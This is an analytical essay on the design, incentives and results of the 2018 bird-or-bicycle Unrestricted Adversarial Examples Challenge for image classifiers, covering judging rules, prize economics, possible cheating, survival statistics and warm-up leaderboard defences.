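| Truncation | The whole object lies inside the frame | A heron whose beak runs past the edge |
| Occlusion | Nothing hides any part of the object | A bicycle behind a lamp post |
| Depiction | The object is a real bicycle or a real, live bird, or a photorealistic rendering of one | A wooden duck |

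The 3D heron passes the last test if it looks like a photograph and fails if it looks like a cartoon.

Some of these tests are open to dispute. It is unclear from the draft whether the space between a bicycle's spokes counts towards half of the image. If only metal and rubber count, few ordinary photographs of bicycles would pass. A bird on a branch usually has its toes partly hidden. Participants noticed such problems. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, a list of questions and proposed changes sent to the project, includes "What's the definition of occluded?" and a complaint about contradictory guidelines on real and depicted objects.

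If all the judges accept the heron as a bird, the defence is broken. The organisers notify its makers, who can appeal to the review board if they find the picture ambiguous. The board either asks more judges or decides for itself. It expects to overrule judges only in exceptional circumstances and must publicly explain any decision to do so. The organisers also publish every image with each judge's answers and identification number, so outsiders can look for judges who answer carelessly.

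Attackers can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, because Brown and colleagues expect that uploading a similar picture will usually be easier. A rough calculation supports this. If each of three judges independently hesitates over a good image 5% of the time, the panel rejects $1-0.95^3\approx 14\%$ of good images, and rejects two in a row only about 2% of the time. Mistaken rejections can still let a bad defence survive, so the board re-examines every rejected attack before anyone wins the defender prize.

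### From a submitted defence to 90 days unbroken

Anyone can submit a defence at any time, but it has to qualify before attackers see it. The organisers run it on the eligibility set, a collection of clean bird and bicycle pictures. They keep the set private and reserve the right to run extra tests, because a model that had memorised those pictures could label them correctly and abstain on everything else.

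The defence must then withstand every attack image that anyone has submitted before. This rule stops people from re-entering a model that attackers have already broken, and it makes entry harder as the collection of images grows. Passing is weak evidence that a defence will withstand new attacks, because the organisers publish the old images and defenders can train on them or store them.

Entrants also have to make their work easy to study. The program must run in a standard software container and use one of four common toolkits, and the review board can reject code that is obfuscated or exceptionally hard to reproduce. The program must process at least one image a minute on a P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2016. That is 1,500 times the 40 milliseconds per image that the Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed. A defender could run dozens of networks on each image, or a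 long search for signs of tampering.

A slow model is also somewhat harder to attack, although slowness doesn't remove any of its mistakes. If a model takes its full minute on each picture, an attack that tries 10,000 versions of a picture takes almost seven days on one processor. Attackers can shorten this by renting more processors or by studying a fast part of the model separately.

Once a defence qualifies, the organisers publish its training code, the code that runs it and its trained weights by the end of the following week. A defence is staked when the review board or the defender's own team offers a small prize for breaking it. The first defence to go 90 days after staking without a single valid attack wins the defender prize.

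### Two versions of the accuracy rule

The paper gives the accuracy requirement in two ways. Its main text says that models must reach 80% accuracy on the eligibility set. The appendix asks for perfect accuracy on 80% of the set, and says elsewhere that a model may abstain on no more than 20% of it. If the appendix means that a model must never be wrong when it gives a label, its rule is stricter. Take an eligibility set of 1,000 pictures and two models:

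| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | At least 80% right | None wrong, at most 20% abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 820 | 30 | 150 | qualifies | fails |
| B | 820 | 0 | 180 | qualifies | qualifies |

Any model that satisfies the second rule also satisfies the first, because a model that abstains on at most 200 pictures and gets none wrong must get at least 800 right. The reverse is not true, since model A satisfies only the first rule. Its 30 errors are already confident mistakes under the contest's definition, provided that the pictures pass the judges' tests.

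The stricter rule better fits the purpose of the contest and the warm-up, whose scoreboard reports each model's accuracy at 80% coverage. The discrepancy would affect who may enter more than who could win. Model A errs on 3% of clean pictures, so an attacker who runs it on his own unaltered photographs of birds and bicycles will find a mistake after about 33 of them on average.

Even model B's result does not prove much. If a model's true rate of confident mistakes on clean pictures is $p$, the probability that it makes none on $N$ random pictures is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx 3/N$, so a perfect run on 1,000 pictures rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass more than a third of the time, and an attacker would need about 1,000 photographs to find a mistake, which would take less than 17 hours at one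 picture a minute.

### Chance and memory

The draft does not say whether a defence may use randomness or keep information from earlier images. The Adversarial Vision Challenge banned both. Brown and colleagues require readable code and published weights, but a program that meets those conditions can still draw a random number for each image.

If a defence is random, the verdict depends on how often the organisers run it. Suppose they run each submission once, and a model classifies an image of a heron as a bicycle in one run out of 100. A team that submits the same image ten times a day for 90 days makes 900 attempts, so its probability of success is $1-0.99^{900}$, or about 99.99%. If the model makes this error only once in 10,000 runs, the team has about a 9% chance of success. In that case, the defence would probably win the prize even though it sometimes makes a confident mistake on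 an unambiguous bird.

A stricter organiser could run each submitted image many times and count any error. A 95% chance of catching a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 runs would require about 30,000 runs per image, which would take three weeks on one processor at the slowest permitted speed.

If a model has memory, the order of the images matters too. It might label the heron "bicycle" the first time and abstain on every later copy. The organisers plan to retest all attacks before awarding the defender prize, and the result would depend on whether they had reset the model and which images it had received beforehand.

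These gaps became more important in 2019, when Goodfellow predicted that the eventual winner would most likely need a defence against correlated attacks and suggested models that keep changing during use. Such models normally need memory or randomness. Ecosyste.ms lists a question to the organisers headed "Hidden randomness in defenses" as still open. It also lists a proposal to add a "closed defense" option, so the requirement to publish everything may not have been final either.

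### Unrestricted, white-box and without an end date

The organisers allowed any image because a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker rotates the picture slightly. A contest with a list of permitted attacks would reward models that handle the attacks on the list.

Human judges also catch small changes that alter what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 model that reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used collection of norm-ball attacks. People also failed to classify many of the attack images that the model got wrong. Those images count as model failures in a norm-ball score, but Brown and colleagues' judges would discard them.

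This design requires a lot of human work. If 20 teams used their full allowance for 90 days, they would send 18,000 images, and with three judges per image, the questions would have to be answered 54,000 times. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which offers a ready-made procedure for testing unrestricted attacks on people, reports that few papers on these attacks included human evaluations and that none of those evaluations gave statistically significant insights. Those papers mostly needed to show that people don't notice a modification, which is harder to establish than whether a picture shows a bird.

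The contest gives attackers white-box access because Brown and colleagues want models that make no confident mistakes, and an attacker without the weights may fail to find mistakes that exist. Full access also prevents a defence from winning through secrecy, but it excludes some reasonable defences. A company that will not publish its model cannot enter, and monitoring for suspicious queries does not help, because attackers search on their own machines and submit one finished image. Defenders therefore face a harder task in the contest than in many real services, where attackers have to experiment on the live system and may attract attention.

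The organisers set no end date so that attackers and defenders could respond to each other many times, as they do with systems in real use. Weekly publication of the attacks also lets contestants check that the judges accepted only clear pictures. But an open-ended contest needs judges, a review board and working software for as long as it lasts, and Brown and colleagues did not say when they would stop if no defence survived. The software was already becoming outdated during the warm-up. Ecosyste.ms lists a report that "Python 3.5 is bitrotten", meaning that the project's code no longer worked properly with that version of the programming language, and someone later asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest.

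Surviving ninety days without a valid attack also doesn't prove that a defence meets the stated goal, because whether anyone finds a mistake depends on how many people try and how hard. The record attack on Madry and colleagues' MNIST model took almost four years to appear, and in this contest one new mistake would be enough to break a defence.

### Does discarding ambiguous images remove the hard cases?

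Brown and Olsson said they wanted the challenge to be "as easy as possible for the defenders", so they discarded ambiguous images. If the images that confuse people also confuse models, this could make the contest too easy, because a defence might win without facing any difficult images.

Some of the tests remove difficult pictures, many of which are clear to people, such as a bicycle behind a lamp post, a distant gull or a wooden duck. Read literally, the occlusion test excludes most bicycles being ridden, because the rider's leg hides part of the frame. Brown and colleagues mention self-driving cars when they explain why confident errors are dangerous, but a car has to deal with cyclists who are partly hidden or far away. Winning would have shown a defence to be reliable only on large, complete, real objects.

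The evidence is less clear for the requirement that all judges agree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares the answers of eight models with the labels in CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. People agreed completely on 3,565 of the 10,000 pictures, and the models gave different answers on 255 of these (7%). The models also gave different answers on 1,391 of the other 6,435 pictures (22%). Keeping only the pictures on which people agreed would therefore remove about 85% of those on which the models differ, but also 5,044 on which all eight models agree. With 50 people, one careless click is enough to prevent unanimity, so a panel of three would discard far fewer pictures of both kinds.

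Results on ImageNet suggest the opposite. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) tests whether unclear labels explain why some models get certain pictures right and others get them wrong. About 9% of these pictures had ambiguous labels, roughly the same share as in the whole dataset. That figure relies partly on a program that picked out suspicious labels for people to check, so it may miss some ambiguity. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) supports the finding. People could recognise all of the hardest pictures in a new test set, which no model had classified correctly. In a separate test on roughly the hardest 5% of pictures, people's average accuracy did not drop.

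For a contest, pictures that people chose to fool models are a better guide than random ones. CATS4ML, an open challenge to find such pictures, had 6,554 pairs of an image and a proposed label. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports that human raters reached no clear majority on 38% of the pairs, partly because some images were artistic depictions. Brown and colleagues' judges would throw out many such images. But on 710 pairs the raters agreed and all six models tested were wrong, so removing the ambiguous images still left hundreds of clear failures.

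Attackers can also generate clear images in large numbers. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes pictures of rooms, buildings and other scenes generated to fool a classifier. Three workers looked at each of 4,800 pictures, and their majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of one type and 99.7% of the other. Unanimous agreement was less common in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), where all five annotators chose the same label for roughly half of the generated images, with some variation between datasets. An attacker who has half of his submissions rejected still has about five valid ones a day, and he needs only one to succeed.

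A task can also be completely unambiguous and still very hard to defend. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) demonstrates this with two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions. A classifier must identify which sphere a point lies on, and the distance from the centre always gives the correct answer. The paper proves that if a model errs on some small, fixed share of one sphere, a typical point on that sphere is within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of an error. This is because, in high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that takes up a fixed share of it. The only way to make the model much more robust on this task is to reduce its ordinary error rate. The theorem does not carry over directly to photographs of birds and bicycles, because they don't lie on spheres.

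Discarding ambiguous images may help defenders more as their models improve. The paper on TRADES, the method behind the winner of the 2018 defence track, shows attack images made against a bird-or-bicycle model. The attack altered a picture of one class until it had obvious features of the other, and the model still gave the right label. A judge who sees a bicycle with recognisable traces of a bird may well decline to answer "definitely no" to the question about birds. An attacker can fool a weak model with changes that nobody notices. If he has to make a bicycle look like a bird to fool a stronger one, the judges may find the image ambiguous before the model mislabels it, and he has to look for the model's mistakes elsewhere.

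## What do the prizes and judging rules reward?

Brown and colleagues planned to divide the prize pool equally between defenders and attackers. The first staked defence to survive 90 days would win the defenders' half, although the draft allows for smaller prizes after shorter periods. The attackers' half would fund many small prizes, one for each staked defence that somebody breaks. People associated with the contest could enter on either side but could not win money. The draft calls the pool large but does not yet set an amount.

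Because an attack prize rewards only the first break of a defence, the contest would show that a model makes a mistake but not how many kinds of mistake it makes.

Teams that break the same defence in the same week share its prize. An attacker who finds a working image on Monday can therefore spend the rest of the week making it clearer for the judges, and risks losing the prize only by waiting past Friday night. By contrast, the Zero Day Initiative, which runs hacking contests for the security company Trend Micro, gives the prize for a target to the first contestant who compromises it. Sharing makes speed less important, but it also makes obvious weaknesses less profitable. If four teams find the same flaw in a week, each gets $250 of a $1,000 prize.

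The organisers publish each week's images before the judges rule on them. Even if the judges reject an image, rivals may learn from it where the model goes wrong, and a rival can send a clearer version the following week. The attacker therefore does better to send several clear versions at once, which the limit of ten a day allows.

### When does it pay to stake one's own defence?

The review board puts up the attack prize for defences that are easy to run and that it thinks have some chance of winning, with preference for work from peer-reviewed venues. Its money is limited, so it expects to pass over some entries. A team whose entry is passed over can put up the attack prize itself. Anyone who breaks the defence wins that money. If nobody does, the team gets it back along with its share of the defender prize.

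Let $S$ be the stake, $D$ the defender prize and $p$ the probability of surviving and winning. On average, staking makes money when

$$pD-(1-p)S>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{S}{S+D}.$$

With an invented defender prize of $50,000, the break-even probabilities are as follows:

| Stake | Smallest chance of winning that justifies it |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.0% |
| $5,000 | 9.1% |
| $25,000 | 33.3% |
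| $50,000 | 50.0% |

A team staking $1,000 should enter even if it thinks attackers have about a 26% chance of breaking its model in any given week, because the model would still have a 2% chance of lasting 90 days.

The chance of winning is lower than the chance of surviving, because another defence may complete its 90 days first. If the board stakes several defences in the same batch and more than one survives, the survivors split the prize. A team that expected to share $50,000 with one other survivor would need a 3.8% chance of winning to justify a $1,000 stake.

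A team that expects the board to choose its defence is usually better off waiting. If a team with a 2% chance pays for itself, it loses $980 on average and gains only an earlier start. The calculation also leaves out reputation. A team might stake at a loss for the publicity, or stay out for fear of a public defeat.

Staking is supposed to separate serious entries from hopeless ones, but attackers can infer from a $1,000 stake only that the team rates its chances above one in 50. A larger stake would show more confidence and pay attackers more, because the stake is the attack prize, but few students can tie up $25,000 for three months.

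### Would the attack prize attract capable attackers?

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) calculated how much work a prize pays for when a company offers money to anyone who can break its encryption. At $125 an hour for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks, which he thought too short even to get into the code. At that rate, a $1,000 attack prize pays for eight hours, and the attacker may find nothing or have to share the prize.

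Schneier made exceptions for contests on problems that researchers already wanted to solve, such as factoring large numbers. The 2018 proposal may be another exception, because researchers can publish a new way of breaking defences even if it wins no prize. Later papers have broken dozens of published defences, so the prospect of publication evidently motivates some people, but it gives them less reason to spend weeks on a model that resembles ones they have already broken.

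Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, model how many people will look for a flaw when a prize is on offer. Suppose a flaw exists with probability $\mu$, searching for it costs a person at least $c$, and a searcher finds an existing flaw with probability $b$. If several people find it, one of them gets the prize $v$ at random. In a very large crowd, the expected number of searchers $\kappa$ settles where

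$$\kappa c=v\mu\left(1-e^{-b\kappa}\right).$$

The left side is the searchers' total spending, and the right side is the expected payout. Since the payout can't exceed $v$, people who search only for money will on average spend no more in total than the prize is worth.

In this model, a flawed defence could win because its reputation discourages attackers from searching for mistakes. In an invented example, the prize is $10,000, searching costs $1,000, and each searcher has a 30% chance of finding an existing mistake. If attackers are certain that the defended model makes mistakes, about nine search, and there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If they put the probability of mistakes at 50%, about three search, and the chance that someone finds an existing mistake falls to 58%. If they put the probability of mistakes below one third, nobody searches for the money.

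Gersbach and colleagues recommend planting an artificial flaw and paying for its discovery, which encourages people to search and helps the organisers estimate how many did. In the 2018 contest, the organisers could stake a decoy defence containing a mistake known to them. They would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that could later prove they had planted the mistake. If the decoy also lasted 90 days, the survival of the other defences would be little evidence of their robustness.

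Some direct evidence suggests that larger prizes bring in better reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied a Google programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, and reports about the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues caution that other events could have contributed, since they compare the periods before and after a single change.

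Higher rewards seem to have done more to attract skilled participants than to increase their number. That would suit a contest in which one expert with one good image can decide the outcome, but it is a reason not to split the attackers' half of the prize money into very small prizes.

The number of attackers matters too. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, where the number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of people looking. Each person found only a limited number in any one programme, probably because people bring different skills and run out of ideas. The draft requires attackers to have published a paper or get permission, which protects the judges from a flood of bad images but may also narrow the range of ideas.

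New programmes also drew people away from old ones. Discoveries peaked soon after a programme opened and then declined roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. If effort against a staked defence followed the same curve, attackers would do 52% of the 90 days' work in the first 30 days and would need about 286 days in all to do twice as much. This probably overstates how fast effort would fall, since discoveries also decline when the easy flaws run out. Still, each new batch of defences would give attackers a reason to abandon the last one. Maillart and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Andy Ozment for a reward that grows until someone claims it, which would give attackers a reason to return to older defences.

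### How could someone win against the spirit of the rules?

Brown and colleagues asked readers to send them ways to cheat. The most obvious is to submit a model that labels only the pictures in the eligibility set. The organisers' extra tests should catch this. A hundred new pictures would be enough, because a legitimate entry would label about 80 of them and this model would label almost none.

It is harder to say whether it would be cheating to enter a model that labels only pictures resembling typical OpenImages photographs and abstains on unusual poses, strange lighting and 3D renderings. The model would pass tests on fresh pictures from the same source, and the rules allow it to abstain on any attack. Attackers could still send it ordinary photographs, so it would have to be reliable on those. It would be less useful than a model that recognised birds and bicycles in general, but the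 prize does not depend on how useful a model is.

To memorise the private set, a team would first have to work out which pictures were in it, which it could do by entering many models. If it suspected the set came from a certain pool of public pictures, it could submit a model that abstained on half of the pool and see how its coverage changed. Repeating this with different halves would gradually identify the pictures in the set. The draft does not limit the number of entries or say how much of the result the organisers would report. A pass-or-fail result gives a team at most one bit of information per entry, while an exact count out of 1,000 can give almost ten. The extra tests also guard against this, and Brown and colleagues cite in their support a 2015 news report about an AI competition that barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu.

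A defence can also survive without being robust if its code is obscure. Schneier lists several ciphers, some widely used for years, that analysts broke within months of learning how they worked. He explains that few analysts want to do the tedious reverse-engineering. The rule against obfuscated programs removes that protection, but readable code doesn't guarantee a sound defence. Brown and colleagues' demonstration uses only a few lines of code to add random noise and replace the model's probabilities with only the chosen class. Together, these changes stop two of the three warm-up attacks. In the main contest, an attacker could remove those lines from his copy and search for mistakes in the network underneath.

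Attackers can also cheat by sending borderline images until the judges wrongly accept one. Suppose each of three judges independently calls an ambiguous picture definite 5% of the time, and the model gives such pictures the other label. All three would wrongly accept about one such picture in 8,000. A team that submits 900 of them over 90 days would have an 11% chance of at least one false break, and 20 teams submitting 18,000 in total would have an 89% chance. Real judges would probably tend to make the same errors, so they would agree on a bad picture more often. Defenders therefore need a right to appeal.

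Under the draft, defenders lose nothing by appealing, so a team close to a $50,000 prize has a strong incentive to dispute even a clear image. Both sides need to be able to trust the board's decision, which is easier because members have no prize at stake and must withdraw from cases involving recent co-authors or other close colleagues. Attackers have much less scope to appeal. By contrast, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules, for a contest on making language models misbehave, let participants appeal whenever they think a successful attack was wrongly rejected, but human judges consider these appeals only after the contest closes.

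An attacker may also save a good image for later. Once he uses it, the organisers publish it, and every new entry must withstand it. If he waits, he may be able to use it on several defences at once. Suppose the image would earn one prize now, or $1+m$ equal prizes after the board stakes $m$ more vulnerable defences. If the opportunity survives the wait with probability $s$, and he otherwise gets nothing, waiting pays when

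$$s(1+m)>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>\frac{1}{1+m}.$$

With three more defences on the way, a probability just over 25% is enough to justify holding back an attack. Under the draft, the board stakes defences in batches and releases all attacks on staked defences together. An attacker can then collect on the whole batch in one week, so he has no reason to wait for the rest of it. He may still prefer to wait for the next batch, and in the meantime nobody could tell from an unbroken defence whether he could break it.

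The difference between the two prizes also gives attackers and defenders a reason to collude. An attacker who can break a defence on day 89 would earn perhaps $1,000 for doing so, but the defender would earn $50,000 if the attacker stayed silent. Both would gain if the defender secretly paid the attacker $10,000 to do that. The board can withhold prizes from cheats, but it would have no way to notice that an attacker had held back a successful image.

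A team could also enter a model with a hidden flaw, persuade the board to stake it and have a friend collect the attack prize. The board's preference for published work makes this harder. The team gains nothing if it staked the model itself, because the friend would only win the team's own money.

### What would 90 unbroken days prove?

Schneier describes a mid-1980s contest for a cipher called FEAL. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher by other methods. The 2018 proposal is fairer because it gives attackers everything they need to study a defence, but an unclaimed prize is still hard to interpret.

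The simplest calculation treats each attempt as an independent draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, a defence survives $N$ attempts with probability

$$(1-q)^N.$$

For a defence to have an even chance of surviving a million attempts, $q$ must be about 7 in 10 million. Attackers test most images on their own machines, so $N$ can be far larger than the number they upload. $N$ also depends on the defence's speed. If a model takes a minute per image, one processor can test 129,600 images in 90 days, and testing a million in that time would take eight processors. If a model takes 40 milliseconds per image, one processor can test a million in about 11 hours. With the same $q$, the slow model would have a 91% chance of surviving 90 days of attempts on one processor. The contest therefore gives defenders a reason to make their models as slow as the rules allow.

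Real attackers use each result to choose the next image instead of drawing images at random, so their chance of success can rise as they go, and the formula makes a defence look safer than it is. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the difference can be. One of its networks, tested on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random points. That result alone would put its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. But a search of up to 1,000 small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, found mistakes on the same spheres.

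A simpler network in the paper had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$. A million random attempts would have a one in 100 trillion chance of finding a mistake, yet 325 of the network's 500 learned coefficients had values that guaranteed mistakes on some inputs. The data were artificial, and nobody knows how rare the mistakes of a good bird-or-bicycle model would be. But a low probability of error on random inputs doesn't mean that an intelligent search will fail.

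Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a network fails under a chosen distribution of inputs, which is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. They use multi-level splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Ten steps with a 10% chance each, for example, give an overall probability of one in 10 billion. This estimate could help to rank models that survive equally long, but it requires a fixed distribution of inputs, which an unrestricted attacker does not have to follow.

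Counting attempts can also make a defence look better tested than it was. A thousand attackers who run the same public program may learn little more than one attacker would. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. Counting teams that use different methods may be more useful. If each team has an independent 20% chance of breaking a defence, it survives five teams 33% of the time but 20 teams only about 1% of the time.

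A weak defence is also more likely to survive by luck when more are entered. If 50 teams each stake a model with an independent 2% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 64%. Suppose instead that one staked defence in 100 makes no confident mistakes, and that each of the others has a 10% chance of surviving 90 days. Only about 9% of the survivors would then be free of confident mistakes. If better attackers cut the flawed models' survival rate to 1%, that share would rise to about 50%.

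A defence's survival is better evidence when more capable attackers have tried harder to break it, but the length of time it has survived doesn't measure their skill or effort. Organisers can try to measure the effort directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in a bounty for getting past a language model's safeguards spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate combines activity logs with hours that participants reported themselves, and may be too high if they exaggerated. A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), asks participants how long each attack took to develop. It counts attack queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, because the others might not have been attacking.

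The organisers of the 2018 contest would have no logs of attackers' private searches. They would have to ask each team how long it had searched, how many images it had tried and what methods it had used. Teams that gave up without submitting anything would matter most, and the organisers might not know who they were.

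## How close have image classifiers come to making no confident mistakes?

No defence has had to survive the contest's 90 days, so nobody knows how long a good one would last. The closest result comes from the warm-up, which tested classifiers against a few attacks fixed in advance. One entry got a perfect score in December 2019. Since then, researchers have tested image classifiers mostly inside norm balls, where a leading model of 2024 still failed on about a quarter of the pictures in a standard test. They have done fewer tests outside norm balls, and the results favour the attacker.

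### What the warm-up tested

Before offering prizes, Brown and colleagues wanted to test their software and make sure that some defence could withstand known attacks. The three attacks they chose run against each submitted model, so the attack images differ between models, but defenders know in advance exactly how the attacker will search for those images.

The spatial grid attack shifts and rotates a picture through every combination on a grid of positions and angles, looking for one that the model gets wrong. For example, nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and nine angles would make 729 versions of each picture.

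The second attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), makes small changes to pixel values within an $L^\infty$ ball. To choose them it needs the gradient $g$, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the model's error, but it can see only the model's outputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so raising and lowering them one at a time would take 301,056 queries for a single step. SPSA changes them all at once. It draws a random list $v$ of +1s and −1s, moves the picture $x$ a small distance $c$ in that direction and in the opposite one, and compares the error $L$ at the two points:

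$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(x+cv)-L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v_i\;\approx\;g_i+\sum_{j\neq i}g_j v_j v_i.$$

Each product $v_jv_i$ is as likely to be +1 as −1, so the unwanted terms cancel out on average, and the mean over many random directions approaches the true gradient.

The boundary attack uses even less information, only the label the model assigns. It starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. The picture ends up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, as close to the original in $L^2$ norm as the attack can get it. The organisers ran this attack on 100 pictures and the other two on 1,000 each.

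They later added common corruptions, which are ordinary image damage such as noise, blur and heavy compression. These involve no attacker, but a classifier that fails on a blurred bicycle is not ready to defend against attacks.

All the scores are accuracy at 80% coverage. Entrants to the warm-up could not write their own rule for abstaining. Their models returned one number for each class, from which the organisers could work out how confident the model was. On the usual definition, the score leaves out the fifth of the images on which the model is least confident. If $K$ is the set of the remaining images, the score is

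$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

A model can therefore score 100% on 1,000 images and still be wrong on up to 200 of them. It also benefits from having its least confident fifth picked out using the whole batch, whereas an entry in the main contest would have to decide about each image by a rule fixed beforehand.

### From 1.6% to a perfect score

Ecosyste.ms reproduces the leaderboard for birds and bicycles. The first two rows list Google Brain's own undefended models, both ResNets, a common type of deep network.

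| Entry | Date | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial grid | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

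The ImageNet model was trained on a much more varied collection of photographs, which probably explains why it did so much better on corruptions and rotations, although the two models may have differed in other ways too. The variety did not help against calculated pixel changes. The ImageNet model made no errors on clean pictures, but its score of 1.6% on SPSA means that it mislabelled about 787 of the 800 images on which it was most confident.

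A second leaderboard, for two classes of MNIST digits, lists only two baselines, again from Google Brain. One used Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and scored 19.6% on SPSA and 0% on both the spatial grid and the boundary attack. Training against one kind of change gave it no protection against rotations. The low SPSA score is more surprising, since Madry and colleagues' own MNIST model kept 88% accuracy through years of attacks within its limit on the size of changes. The warm-up may have allowed larger changes, or Google Brain's copy may have been weaker.

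TRADESv2 came from Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Xin Li of Lehigh University. Its name refers to TRADES, the training method behind the winner of the 2018 defence track. The organisers listed the entry as not open source, so less is known about how the team applied the method here. Its 95% score on the boundary attack amounts to four or five mistakes, and in the main contest any one of those images would have broken the defence if the judges had found it clear.

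Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the last entry. The organisers had taken the SPSA attack from a paper Uesato co-wrote. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the note published with the code, the entry started as an ImageNet model trained with a local linearity regulariser and was then adversarially trained on birds and bicycles.

A regulariser is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. This one comes from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a 2019 paper by Qin and colleagues. Let $\ell(x)$ be the network's loss on a picture, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a small change $\delta$, a straight-line approximation puts the new loss at $\ell(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$. The regulariser measures how far off this approximation can be within the norm ball:

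$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

It follows that no permitted change can raise the loss above a known sum:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;\ell(x)+|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

Training reduces all three terms. With two classes, the network errs only when the correct label's probability falls below one half, meaning the loss exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the three terms are at most 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10 on some picture, the loss can't exceed 0.35, so no permitted change causes an error. In practice nobody can compute $\gamma$ exactly for a large network, so training relies on a search that may miss the true maximum. The inequality therefore explains why the method helps but doesn't prove that a given picture is safe.

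The regulariser also addresses a known weakness of adversarial training called gradient masking. If the attack used in training takes only a few steps, a network can learn a curved loss surface whose gradient sends the attack in a useless direction. The errors are still there, and an attack with more steps finds them. Penalising curvature makes it harder for the network to learn to mask its gradients.

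The winning model's perfect score on the warm-up's boundary attack rests on 80 counted images, and a model that failed on 3.7% of such images would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. More importantly, all the warm-up attacks were black-box, while attackers in the main contest would have had the model's weights. In the 2019 paper, an ImageNet classifier trained with the regulariser had 47% accuracy against a strong white-box attack that could change each pixel value by 4 steps out of 255. A bird-or-bicycle model should do much better, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, but the method doesn't remove all mistakes even when the changes are this small.

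### A defence made of noise

Brown and colleagues expected people to solve the warm-up in uninteresting ways, and they wrote one such solution themselves to show it was possible. Their solution adds a few lines of code around an ordinary classifier. The code adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value, then replaces the larger of the model's two output numbers with a 1 and the smaller with a 0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that standard deviation is about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

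The clipped outputs defeat SPSA. Unless the label changes between $x+cv$ and $x-cv$, the model's output is identical at both points, so the estimated gradient is zero. The noise defeats the boundary attack because, close to the boundary, the same picture gets "bird" on one query and "bicycle" on the next, so the attack keeps bad steps and discards good ones. Neither clipping nor noise affects the spatial grid, because a brute-force search doesn't need a gradient or a boundary.

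The underlying classifier is unchanged, and an attacker who suspects noise can send the same picture 100 times and count how often the answer is "bird". That share estimates the probability of a "bird" answer to within about five percentage points, and near the boundary this probability varies smoothly with the picture. The noise therefore lets the attacker recover the information that the clipping removed, using a hundred times as many queries.

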